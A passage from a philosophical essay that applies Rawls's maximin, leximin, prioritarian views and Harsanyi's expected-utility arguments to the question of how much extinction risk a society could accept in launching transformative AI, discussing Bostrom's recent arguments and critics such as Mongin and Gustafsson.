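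The ex ante version is the closer of the two to what Rawls had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained maximin by saying that a party should choose as if an enemy were going to assign her place in society. An enemy with only that power would put her among the dying, so she would want the gamble. She would refuse it only if the enemy could also decide whether the technology was lethal. Rawls had no reason to give the enemy that power, because he was comparing societies whose general results he took to be settled.

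### When forgoing is not safe either

Now suppose that a large asteroid or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone even if nobody launches the technology. The lowest number under forgoing is then also 0, so the options tie and worst-case maximin no longer gives any reason to refuse the gamble. This holds however small the extra risk is, but it must be a risk of immediate death, since a disaster thirty years from now would still leave the dying with their 2 years.

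Ex ante maximin's recommendation changes much less. If forgoing transformative AI carries a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, the dying can expect to live 1.8 years instead of 2, and the highest acceptable p rises from 96.7 per cent to 97 per cent.

A party can break the tie with leximin, which compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured a rule of this kind for distributions, where it moves from the worst-off individual to the second worst-off. In the table, the worst outcomes are both zero, so leximin compares 2 years with 60 and recommends the gamble. It does so whatever p is, even if the technology is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone.

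So a one-in-a-billion chance of an extinction-causing asteroid can switch the rule from forbidding the gamble outright to endorsing it outright. Harsanyi identified the underlying fault in 1975, when he argued that it is extremely irrational to let conduct depend wholly on a very unlikely misfortune, however unlikely one thinks it is. In maximin's leximin form, this fault makes people reckless, although Harsanyi's objection is usually read as a complaint that maximin makes them too timid.

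The leximin verdict can also change with how one counts outcomes. A dying person might be in any of three situations: the asteroid strikes whatever humanity decides, there is no asteroid and the technology would be lethal, or there is no asteroid and the technology would turn out well. Forgoing the technology gives her 0, 2 and 2 years respectively, while the gamble gives her 0, 0 and 60. The worst outcomes tie at 0, but the second-worst is 2 years for forgoing and 0 for the gamble, so leximin now favours forgoing.

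To get the opposite answer, she has to count the gamble's two zeros as a single outcome, on the ground that she is equally dead in both. But counting this way leads to absurd advice. A safer version of the technology might give her 0, 2 and 60 years in the three situations. It is never worse than the gamble and sometimes better, but she would have to reject it because its second-worst outcome is 2 years and the gamble's is 60.

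Listing situations separately doesn't always favor forgoing the technology either. Bostrom hopes that successful AI would help to prevent other catastrophes. If it would stop the asteroid, there are four situations, since the asteroid may or may not be coming and the technology may or may not be lethal. Ordered from worst to best, forgoing gives her 0, 0, 2 and 2, while the gamble gives her 0, 0, 60 and 60, so leximin again recommends the gamble. This recommendation is hard to trust because it changes with the extinction risks included.

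### Bostrom on maximin and the end of the world

Bostrom described the effect of background risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before he wrote about the timing of superintelligence. He observed that people can never eliminate the possibility of extinction. For example, a "vacuum phase transition", a change in the physical state of empty space, might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. He concluded that maximin would have people choose "the act that has the greatest benefits under the assumption of impending extinction", which he said meant that everyone should start partying.

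Bostrom's remark concerns how the options differ once extinction is on its way. It is easy to remember it as the slightly different claim that maximin treats extinction as certain. That is close to how Harsanyi described the rule, since he thought that anyone who followed it was in effect assigning a probability of one, or nearly one, to the worst possibility. In the table, everyone has 0 years in the worst case whichever option is chosen, so worst-case maximin is indifferent. If the last few hours count for something, maximin is no longer indifferent. Under that rule, a researcher who could spend this afternoon testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour or having a picnic with her children should have the picnic, because the tests would do her no good if the world ended this evening.

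People who adopt worst-case maximin because they fear catastrophe would thus have to stop trying to prevent one. This is a serious objection to the rule as a general policy on extinction, but Bostrom says in a note that his criticism need not apply to "maximin" as the term is used in welfare economics. There, following Rawls, it means choosing the state in which the least well-off classes have the best expectations. This is ex ante maximin, which takes probabilities into account.

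Bostrom's own proposal was a rule of thumb he called maxipok, under which people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", one that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, if extinction is the only disaster in question, humanity should choose whichever option has the lower overall risk of extinction. It should therefore take the gamble on AI if the technology would remove more risk than it added.

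This is much better than partying, but it ignores the difference between 2 years and 60. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Against Maxipok* that the rule assumes possible futures are strongly polarised, so that avoiding catastrophe is nearly all that matters. The dying person in the table has a similar objection on a much smaller scale, since a future can count as okay under this rule and still contain no cure for her.

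It is also unclear whether maxipok would favour forgoing the technology permanently. Bostrom counts more than extinction as an existential disaster, including "technological arrest", in which humanity survives but stops advancing. In another note he suggested that if a good future is one that people then alive would live to see, the 150,000 deaths a day at the time were part of an ongoing disaster. This was a brief, early version of his 2026 argument that forgoing AI means people now alive will die within a normal lifespan.

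### The flight and the two patients

Background risk also changes Harsanyi's best-known counterexample, in which maximin requires someone to take a poor job in New York over an excellent one in Chicago because her flight to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi assumed that she had no chance of dying soon from anything other than a plane crash. If she could also die in New York, for example by choking on her lunch, then death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and worst-case maximin is indifferent between them. Leximin would then favor Chicago because the job there is better, even if the plane were almost certain to crash.

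Harsanyi could accept all this and keep his conclusion, because maximin ignores how likely the plane is to crash, whether it recommends that the traveler stay home, recommends that she board a doomed plane or leaves her choice undecided.

Harsanyi's other main counterexample, about distribution, involves a doctor who has two patients critically ill with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him several more months. Harsanyi argued that under Rawls's difference principle the drug would go to B, who is less fortunate, whereas under common sense and utilitarianism it would go to A, because it would do him much more good.

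This result, like the one for the AI gamble, depends on what one compares. One patient dies at once whichever one the doctor treats, so if she compares only the years each has left after her choice, maximin ranks her two options equally. Leximin would break the tie by comparing A's full recovery with B's several months, and would treat A, as Harsanyi wanted. The doctor reaches the answer he criticised, treating B, only if she identifies B as the worst off because of his cancer and then does whatever is best for him.

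That is quite a natural way to think about priority for the worst off, and it is how ex ante maximin treats the dying in the table. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people will die in the next two years, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's population. Ex ante maximin would accept a 90 per cent risk of extinction to give this group 4 more expected years, even though the other 98.5 per cent would lose 44. This sacrifices far more people than Harsanyi's example, in which the doctor has only one other patient.

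He gave a still more extreme case, in which a society could slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but only by spending so much that its most gifted students had to go without higher education. The difference principle would require the spending no matter how many students lost their places. Rawls defended results of this kind by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource to which he has no prior right does not use him as a means. If it did, he argued, giving absolute priority to one person's minor need would use everyone else in the same way. The healthy could make a similar objection to a 90 per cent gamble on their lives.

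### Is an extinction gamble small-scale?

Rawls replied to the patients example in 1974, and Harsanyi quotes the reply in a postscript. Rawls said that maximin was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students, and called it "a macro not a micro principle". He was defending maximin as a standard for distributions, so his reply doesn't address the flight example, which is about taking risks.

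Harsanyi called the reply "singularly inept". One can replace the two patients with a health service that must decide whether to concentrate its resources on the patients who would benefit most or on those who are most hopelessly ill. This decision affects several hundred thousand people in any large country, and Harsanyi thought the right answer was the same as for the two patients. He also asked whether Rawls believed that the basic principles of morality changed above a certain number of people, and if so, what determined that number.

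If scale means the number of people affected, a choice that could kill everyone is as large-scale as a choice can be, and Rawls could have no objection to applying maximin to it. But a more charitable reading is that he meant a difference in kind. His principle was for the basic structure of a society, and a hospital's rule for rationing antibiotics is only one of many decisions that people make within such a structure. On this reading, a decision about a single technology could affect eight billion people and still be the wrong kind of decision for maximin.

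According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the choice of basic structure was special because it was exceptionally grave, nobody could repeat or renegotiate it, and it determined all of a person's future prospects. The encyclopedia compares the parties' caution to buying insurance, and argues that even someone who loves taking risks should protect her basic liberties, because without them she might never get to take any risks. The extinction gamble has these three features more clearly than almost any other policy. Nobody can renegotiate extinction, while a society that declines the gamble today can usually still take it later.

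Being able to take the gamble later is a good reason for healthy people to wait, but a much weaker one for people who are dying. A woman with two years to live can't take the gamble in ten years, so forgoing it now is as irrevocable for her as extinction. Rawls's parties face an irrevocable choice whichever principles they select. In the AI gamble, whether forgoing is irrevocable depends on how long a person has to live, which a party behind the veil doesn't know.

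The gamble therefore seems to be large-scale in the sense that matters to Rawls, even though it isn't a choice of basic structure. This answers the objection that maximin doesn't apply here, but it doesn't show that maximin recommends caution. If the worst-off group is the dying, a macro principle concerned with that group's prospects favours going ahead.

### The prioritarian argument for speed

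Prioritarianism gives the worst off priority, but not absolute priority. It gives a benefit more moral weight the worse off its recipient is, so large gains to the fortunate can still outweigh small gains to the unfortunate. Bostrom uses this view to argue for launching superintelligence sooner than he would otherwise recommend, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

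Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries have young populations. If poor people tended to have more years left than rich people, they would have more to lose from an early launch, and giving them priority would favour delay. He answers that the gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can be more than 25 years. The gap in average years left is smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but people in rich countries still have more years left. He thinks it plausible that poor people in general also have fewer years left on average.

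Bostrom separates this argument from the point that an extra year may be worth more to someone who has few. A hundred dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. But even if a rich man urgently needs cash for a taxi and would benefit just as much, a prioritarian would rather give the money to the poor person. Similarly, she would give an extra year to someone with a short life both because he would get more from it and because he is already worse off.

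The size of the effect depends on where the extra weight goes. Suppose one person in ten in the table is dying. If every year counts equally, forgoing gives an average of 45.2 years, and the gamble is better when p is below about 25 per cent. Bostrom gives extra weight to the interests of people who are currently badly off. If years count five times as much when they go to the dying, the limit rises to about 45 per cent.

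In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson compares two other standard ways to apply prioritarianism to risky choices. The ex ante form gives priority to people whose expected well-being is low. The ex post form gives priority, within each final outcome, to the people who are badly off, and then averages over outcomes. A simple way to express priority is to take the square root of each person's years, which makes the first few years count for much more than later ones. With one person in ten dying, the gamble is acceptable under the ex ante form up to a risk of about 29 per cent, but under the ex post form only up to 16 per cent.

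An ex ante prioritarian is therefore bolder than someone who counts every year equally, because the gamble gives the dying the same prospects as everyone else. An ex post prioritarian, who looks at final outcomes, is more cautious and has to give a great deal of weight to the gamble's bad outcome, because it puts the whole population in the worst position there is. A formula other than the square root would change the figures but not this order, as long as success would leave everyone equally well off and better off than anyone would be without it.

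This is an important qualification to Bostrom's argument. He is right that the people who are now worst off have most to gain, but if the gamble fails, a healthy ten-year-old girl will be as badly off as anyone in the table. Bostrom models something similar under another heading. When he assumes that extra years matter less to people who already have many, the best launch date generally moves later. A reader who favours ex post priority could count these results as part of the prioritarian case.

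Both forms have difficulties. If p is 16.5 per cent, the gamble gives everyone an expectation of 50.1 years, so both groups have better prospects than if they forgo it. The ex post prioritarian still refuses it. The ex ante form avoids this result in a single choice, but Gustafsson argues that it violates the corresponding principle in a sequence of choices.

### Who has had enough life?

Whether old people are badly off at all depends on which years of life we count. Bostrom gives the example of two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30. There is one dose of a therapy that would let its recipient live to 50. If we count the years each has left, the 20-year-old is worse off and has the stronger claim to the dose. If we count the years each has already lived, the 10-year-old does. If we count total lifespan, their claims are equal, since each will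 otherwise die at 30.

Bostrom rejects deciding the matter by years already lived, because he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a better claim simply for being younger. Giving priority to people with the fewest years remaining favours the old, and so an earlier launch. If priority goes instead to people with the shortest total lives, in rich countries these will be people now aged about 80, provided recent progress in medicine continues. A child can expect decades of medical improvements, and someone who has reached 100 has already outlived most people. This approach would therefore give the young less weight there and again favour an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

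The view most favourable to delay is what Bostrom calls the "full cup". A life is like a cup of limited capacity, and after about seventy years, more years add little value. On this view it is bad to die at 30, but not much worse to die at 75 than at 500.

A party who accepted the full cup would have reason to be more careful. The centuries of extra life that superintelligence might bring would lose most of their value, though a better quality of life would still count. The young would become the worse-off group because they have not yet had their seventy years. They would also have the most to lose from a failed launch, while a man of 80 would have little to gain or lose. Bostrom accepts that the best date for superintelligence would then be significantly later.

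He doubts this view. People may think seventy years is enough because old age now tends to bring illness, pain and loneliness. If medicine could restore an 80-year-old to full health, and her friends were also going to live, it isn't obvious why her next decade should be worth less than her third. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. Patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less.

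The study is good evidence that very old people still value their lives. It is weaker evidence that they would want to live for centuries, since a patient who won't trade away two months of her last year may still not want another four hundred years. Someone could also hold a milder version of the view, that life after seventy is well worth having but a person who has missed the years before it has a stronger claim. This would fit the patients' answers and still give extra weight to the young.

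Even the strict version would do little to make ex ante maximin more cautious. Some of the people with 2 years left are children, and nobody thinks they have already had their fair share of life. A party choosing on behalf of the worst off would now be choosing for a dying eight-year-old girl instead of a dying 78-year-old man, and the girl has even more to gain from a cure.

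## How does Harsanyi get from ignorance to expected utility?

A party who chooses on behalf of the worst off acts as if she were sure to be the dying girl. Harsanyi thought that an impartial observer should instead assume she is equally likely to be each person, including the girl and every healthy person who would lose decades if the gamble failed. From this he argued that a society should maximise its members' average utility. He also reached much the same conclusion with a second argument that doesn't use a veil.

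### The impartial observer

Harsanyi began by separating personal preferences from moral judgements. In his example, a man prefers capitalism to socialism because he is wealthy under capitalism and would be at best a minor official under socialism. This is only a personal preference, but it would become a moral judgement if the man chose without knowing his position under either system, or at least tried seriously to disregard it. Harsanyi thought the man would be in this state of ignorance if he had the same chance of occupying every position, from the best to the worst.

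The observer then has to imagine what each position is like. William Vickrey, who had the idea first, compared her to an immigrant choosing between communities without knowing what he would earn in any of them. The immigrant keeps his own tastes wherever he settles. According to Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Harsanyi's 1953 version was not clearly different, but in a footnote two years later he required the observer to imagine having each person's attitudes and tastes as well as his circumstances. To judge whether a menu with a lot of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, a university has to ask whether the students like fish, not whether the vice-chancellor does. Similarly, an observer who imagines being a monk with no wish to live past eighty should value extra centuries as the monk would.

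To compare these lives she needs numbers, and she gets them from choices between risky prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the method with fruit. Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. If a strawberry is as good to you as a 70 per cent chance of a banana and a 30 per cent chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.7. This works for every prospect if your preferences satisfy four axioms:

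- Completeness: you can rank any two prospects, or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you like a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, you like the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.

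To the observer, a society of n people is a lottery with n equally likely results. If u<sub>i</sub>(x) is the utility of arrangement x to someone in person i's place, with i's own preferences, the value of x to her is

(1/n) · Σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub>(x).

This is the average utility of the society's members. When n is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total, so the rule is a form of utilitarianism. If the arrangement is risky, each u<sub>i</sub> is an expected utility, and the calculation includes p. If we measure utility in years, this calculation gives the earlier limit of about 25 per cent for a population in which one person in ten is dying.

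Maximin violates the continuity axiom. This axiom implies that if a long life is better than forty years, and forty years are better than immediate death, then some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for the long life. Daskal thinks rejecting the axiom is the most natural reply for a follower of Rawls, who could hold that some outcomes are too bad to risk for any lesser good. He doubts this reply can save the difference principle, though it may support part of Rawls's case for basic liberties. He points out that people who take a painkiller for a headache act as if a small enough risk to their most important projects were acceptable.

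Someone who accepts a small risk of her own death when she crosses a road, but refuses any risk of extinction, however small, would have to say that everyone's death is worse in kind than her own. Harsanyi's observer cannot say this, because she counts only what happens to each person, and in an extinction each person suffers one death.

### The argument without a veil

Harsanyi's second argument, the aggregation theorem of 1955, has three premises in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version. The first two are that what is good for each individual satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that what is good overall does too. The third is ex ante Pareto, which says that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The argument doesn't involve an observer, so no one has to imagine being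 someone else or having an equal chance of being each person.

Take Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both dislike coconuts. Consider two ways of tossing a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Each of them has an even chance of the preferred fruit under either plan, so by ex ante Pareto the plans are equally good. Write V(a, s) for the overall value of Ann's getting an apple and Bob's getting a strawberry, with 0 in place of a letter for a coconut, and set V(0, 0) at zero. Since overall value follows expected utility,

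½ V(a, s) + ½ V(0, 0) = ½ V(a, 0) + ½ V(0, s),

and therefore

V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s).

The value of the pair is the sum of the values of its parts. When only Ann's fruit is at stake, ex ante Pareto also implies that V(a, 0) is her utility multiplied by some weight. The same holds for Bob, so overall value is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The aggregation theorem does not guarantee equal weights. The observer gives people equal weight because she has an equal chance of being each of them, but the theorem needs a further principle of impartiality, that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. The theorem's advantage is that someone who finds it absurd to imagine having a stranger's personality can still accept it.

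The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the premises give no weight to fair chances. Suppose Ann and Bob need a drug equally and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, so independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people think the coin is fairer. A defender can reply that denying Bob any chance wrongs him further, and that the description of the outcome should include this wrong. The reply is reasonable, but the axioms become difficult to test if people can redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom gives an awkward result.

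### Does ignorance make the chances equal?

Mongin finds two steps in Harsanyi's defence of equal chances, one from impartiality to ignorance and one from ignorance to equal probabilities. He thinks neither is logically compelling and the second is especially easy to criticise. The second relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. A familiar problem is that the probabilities then depend on how the possibilities are listed. If I know nothing about a stranger's nationality, the chance of her being Peruvian is one half when I list the options as "Peruvian" and "not Peruvian", but about one in two hundred when I list the world's countries.

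Harsanyi's observer has an obvious list of people she might be, because she will be exactly one of n people. She has no such list of outcomes for the technology. If the possible outcomes are that it kills everyone or turns out well, the principle of indifference gives a p of one half. If she adds the possibility that it leaves people alive but powerless, p falls to a third. So even if the equal-chance assumption is sound, it concerns only who she is, and she has to get p from somewhere else.

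In a footnote, Harsanyi also defends the assumption by saying it can express the purely moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start. Mongin is uneasy about this defence. The argument was interesting partly because it seemed to derive equal treatment from ignorance, and it loses much of that interest if it assumes equal treatment. He explores a version in which observers may have different probabilities of being each person. It yields a weighted sum of utilities whose weights vary between observers, which falls short of utilitarianism.

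The moral defence still seems better. An observer who gave herself a 90 per cent chance of being rich would favour the rich, even if she had a clever argument about probability. But this defence will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Rawls did, that equal concern means something other than averaging.

Rawls himself objected to using probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi answered by imagining a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if he loses. It would be silly to refuse both, and whichever you take, you act as if you thought that result at least as likely as not. Harsanyi concluded that a consistent chooser cannot avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. His argument, like a similar one by Milton Friedman, does not show that the implied probability is a good one.

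Rawls also thought choosing by maximin would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replied that if the original position were a historical event, everyone except the worst off could complain that an ancestor had given the worst off too much.

Disagreement about p is also a problem for the aggregation theorem. Mongin and Pivato find that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well from known risks to cases where people rely on their own probabilities. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* similarly criticizes his theory for requiring information about probabilities that people facing real decisions often lack.

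The difficulty is clearest with ex ante Pareto. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is certain that he is the better shot. One of them must be badly wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. Two rival governments might likewise both favour building a dangerous AI system because each expects to control it. The theorem is easier to defend when everyone accepts the same p, as the standard gamble assumes.

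### Does utility measure how well a life goes?

Suppose Ann is indifferent between 40 more years of life for certain and a coin flip between 100 more years and immediate death. If death has a utility of 0 and 100 years a utility of 1, then 40 years has a utility of 0.5. She may be indifferent because the first 40 years would give her half the value of the full 100, or because they would give her only two fifths of it and she dislikes risking her life on a coin flip. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so her utilities are too.

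This is the basis of the best-known objection to Harsanyi, which the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark developed. They accept that his theorems may show that overall good is a sum of utilities, meaning numbers that represent choices under risk. But utilitarianism is the view that overall good is a sum of well-being, and the two sums can differ. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. Someone who added up these utilities would prefer the equal distribution, although total well-being is the same in both, so she would be a prioritarian rather than a utilitarian.

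Rawls similarly worried that such utilities mainly express people's attitudes to gambling, which he thought have no moral significance. Harsanyi called this a misinterpretation. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to him as $5 does, perhaps because he badly needs a large sum. In the same way, a student who would take serious risks to go to university shows how much she wants to go. People often do take risks because the outcome matters so much to them, but some buy lottery tickets because they enjoy the suspense.

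Greaves gives a fuller defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, where she calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". She points out that a cube "twice as big" as another could have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, and sometimes that a change mattered more to a poor man than to a rich one, but what they said didn't fix an exact scale. On this view Harsanyi was proposing a precise meaning for "well-being", not confusing it with utility, and he then showed that the resulting form of utilitarianism follows from his premises.

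She may be right about the word, but the choice of scale has practical effects when lives become very long. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe another method, used by health economists, which measures a state by how many years in it are as good as one year in some better state. This method assumes that a life's value is the sum of the values of its years, so 1,400 healthy years are 35 times as good as 40. A scale built from people's choices under risk would probably put the ratio far lower, since few people would give up 40 healthy years for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 and a 97 per cent chance of immediate death. A society's decision about AI could therefore depend on which quantity it maximised.

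Whether utility measures well-being matters only where people's interests conflict. Suppose everyone is alike and each person, given her own prospects and feelings about risk, would rather take the gamble. Ex ante Pareto then favours the gamble, and nobody has to add up utilities or settle that question. But if a woman of 85 would gain from going ahead and a boy of ten would lose, the observer has to weigh her gain against his loss, and so needs an answer.

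### Whose caution counts?

People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose half the population is like Bob, who cares only about his expected number of years, and half is like Ann, whose utility is the square root of her years. Each must choose between 40 years for certain and a gamble that gives either 60 years or none. Bob would accept up to a 33 per cent risk of getting none, and Ann up to about 18 per cent.

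In Vickrey's version, the observer uses her own attitude to risk, so a bold observer and a cautious one would disagree. Vickrey avoided this disagreement only by assuming, in effect, that everyone has the same attitude, which is false. Harsanyi's observer uses Ann's caution when she imagines being Ann and Bob's boldness when she imagines being Bob. If sixty years of life are worth the same to both of them, her limit is about 26 per cent. If she judges that Ann has twice as much at stake, her limit falls to about 23 per cent.

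So the limit depends on how she compares what is at stake for Ann and for Bob. Harsanyi agreed with Rawls that equating everyone's best and worst possible lives would need arbitrary moral assumptions, so he appealed to psychology instead. If I had your biology and your life history, I would presumably have your preferences, so asking whether you are better off than I am amounts to asking how well off I would be under different conditions. People often get such comparisons wrong, but they make them constantly, for instance when deciding which of two friends needs their time more urgently.

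Mongin thinks this account hides an assumption that all observers rank lives in the same way. Knowledge of psychology does not guarantee that they will. Adapting a fable by La Fontaine, Mongin imagines a banker who would prefer to be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, and a shoemaker who would prefer to be rich and worried like the banker. They could disagree even if each understood the other's life perfectly, because even a complete science of what makes bankers anxious would not tell the shoemaker how to rank a banker's life against his own. Likewise, two impartial and well-informed observers could disagree about how much Ann has at stake, so that one would stop at 23 per cent and the other would go on to 26. Mongin concludes that the argument proves something but cannot take us all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism.

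Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the aggregation theorem as a claim about what is good for people, which may differ from what they prefer. They show that if well-being is comparable between people and it makes no difference who has which level, then the right attitude to risks in well-being must be the same for everyone. They admit that this is surprising. But they suggest that if there has to be a single attitude, neutrality is a special candidate because it is symmetrical, favouring neither caution nor daring. Utility would then measure well-being, and Sen's objection would no longer apply.

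The drawback of risk neutrality about well-being is that a coin flip between doubling one's well-being and losing it all would be as good as keeping what one has. Neutrality would also mean that Ann's caution is reasonable only if later years are worth less to her than earlier ones. If she simply hates risking her life, a neutral observer would overrule her, which fits badly with Harsanyi's instruction to take on her preferences.

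### Reciprocity and impersonal concern

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different conclusions about justice because they wanted to model different moral ideals, so neither won the argument. He disagrees with the many commentators who think Harsanyi won because he applied decision theory correctly and Rawls did not.

As Moehler understands them, Harsanyi's ideal is impersonal concern and Rawls's is reciprocity between separate persons. A sensible woman will have a painful tooth out today to avoid worse pain next month. Harsanyi's observer treats a whole society the same way, accepting a loss in one life for a larger gain in another, since either life might be hers. But outside the veil, the loss and the gain fall on different people. Rawls wanted terms that each person could accept from the others, and he didn't think a larger gain to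 someone else was enough to justify a person's loss. On this reading, his refusal to let the parties assume an equal chance of being anyone was a moral decision rather than a mistake about probability.

Moehler's reading explains why neither side could persuade the other by refining the theory of choice. It also implies that a Rawlsian can cite the separateness of persons as a reason not to treat the chance of being the dying girl like an ordinary risk in one's own life, but not as a reason to ignore evidence about whether the technology is lethal. She could refuse to average over people and still use her best estimate of p. Reciprocity and impersonal concern lead to similar conclusions unless people's stakes in the gamble differ, as those of the old and the young do.

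### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone

Harsanyi's approach has a consequence for extinction that many people find hard to accept. Compare three disasters:

| | Each person's chance of dying | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that somebody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies | 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| One person in ten dies, chosen by lottery | 10 per cent | 0 | 100 per cent |
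| One person in ten dies, in a known region | 100 per cent there, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 100 per cent |

Harsanyi's observer considers all three cases equally bad, as long as the living are equally well off in each. She doesn't know who she is, so even in the third case she has a 10 per cent chance of living in the doomed region. The economist Charles Jones, who has used expected utility to weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction, concedes that many people reject the idea that the death of a tenth of humanity and a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying are equally bad.

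The first two disasters have the same structure as the two ways of tossing a coin for fruit, in that people share their luck in only one of them. Someone who accepts ex ante Pareto has to treat the two disasters alike, because each person's prospects are the same in both.

She also has a good argument against those who disagree. Suppose they dislike extinction so much that they would rather have 11 per cent of people, chosen by lottery, die for certain than accept a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Their choice raises each person's risk of death from 10 to 11 per cent. If people care only about their own survival, everyone would vote to take the 10 per cent chance instead, and it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone could overrule them.

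In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that aversion to catastrophe also conflicts with a common idea of fairness. Two miners work in separate tunnels, and their employer can either expose each to a 10 per cent risk of death or expose one to a 20 per cent risk and the other to none. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, and sharing the danger seems fairer. If the risks are independent, sharing gives an 81 per cent chance of no deaths, an 18 per cent chance of one and a 1 per cent chance of two. Concentrating the danger gives an 80 per cent chance of no deaths and a 20 per cent chance of one. Sharing therefore replaces a 2 per cent chance of one death with a 1 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of two. Someone who judges by the expected utility of the number of deaths, and who prefers to share the danger, must prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths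 to one certain death, which is the opposite of aversion to catastrophe. She can avoid this conclusion by treating fairness as a separate value, but then she has to decide how many extra deaths it is worth.

Judging ex post need not support aversion to catastrophe either, since concern for whoever ends up worst off can favour a shared risk. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, who defended the ex post approach with Voorhoeve, has proposed a method with this result. For each final outcome, he finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels by probability. Suppose each survivor has 40 years and we use square roots to give priority to the worse off. If one person in ten is sure to die, the equivalent level is 32.4 years. If there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, the average is 0.9 × 40, or 36 years. The shared gamble comes out better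 because it never leaves some people dead while others live. An ex post prioritarian who just averages the square roots would treat the two disasters alike, as a utilitarian would.

Many people will feel that these arguments leave out what is special about extinction. If a tenth of humanity dies, the survivors can mourn the dead, preserve their languages and finish their work. One possible explanation is that extinction also prevents all future lives, but Harsanyi's argument holds population size fixed. Another is that humanity's survival matters apart from its effects on any individual. Harsanyi's premises rule this out, because he wanted morality to take no account of "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Anyone who thinks that such interests or values do matter in themselves will reject ex ante Pareto, and can consistently prefer the 11 per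 cent.

Harsanyi's approach can still accommodate some of the feeling, because the observer takes on people's actual preferences, and few people care only about their own survival. If one person in ten dies by lottery, the chance that a mother of two and both her children die is only about one in a thousand, compared with one in ten if everyone lives or dies together. If she most wants some of her family to go on, the lottery is much better. But it also gives her a 17 per cent chance of outliving at least one of her children, which can't happen if everyone shares the same fate, and she may dread that more than anything. An economist can use the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs to estimate how they value small risks to their own lives, but not to tell which of these fears is stronger.

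## How large an extinction risk would expected utility accept?

A party who maximises expected utility has no fixed limit on the risk she will run, because her limit rises with the size of the prize. If she counts every year equally, she gives up the 40 years of the standard gamble for a chance of B years whenever

(1 − p) × B > 40,

so her risk cut-off is

p* = 1 − 40/B.

If success would give everyone 60 years, she accepts any risk of extinction below one third. If it would give them 1,400 years, she accepts any risk below 97 per cent, the figure in Bostrom's 2026 working paper. Under this formula, she would accept a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies even if success gave each person only about four and a half extra years.

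Most people would find these figures alarming, and the formula leaves out a good deal that might bring them down.

### The heart patient

Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient makes the high figures seem less strange. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, during which a small daily risk of a fatal attack accumulates. Surgery might kill her today, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on her attitude to risk, how much she cares about later years, how much better she would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

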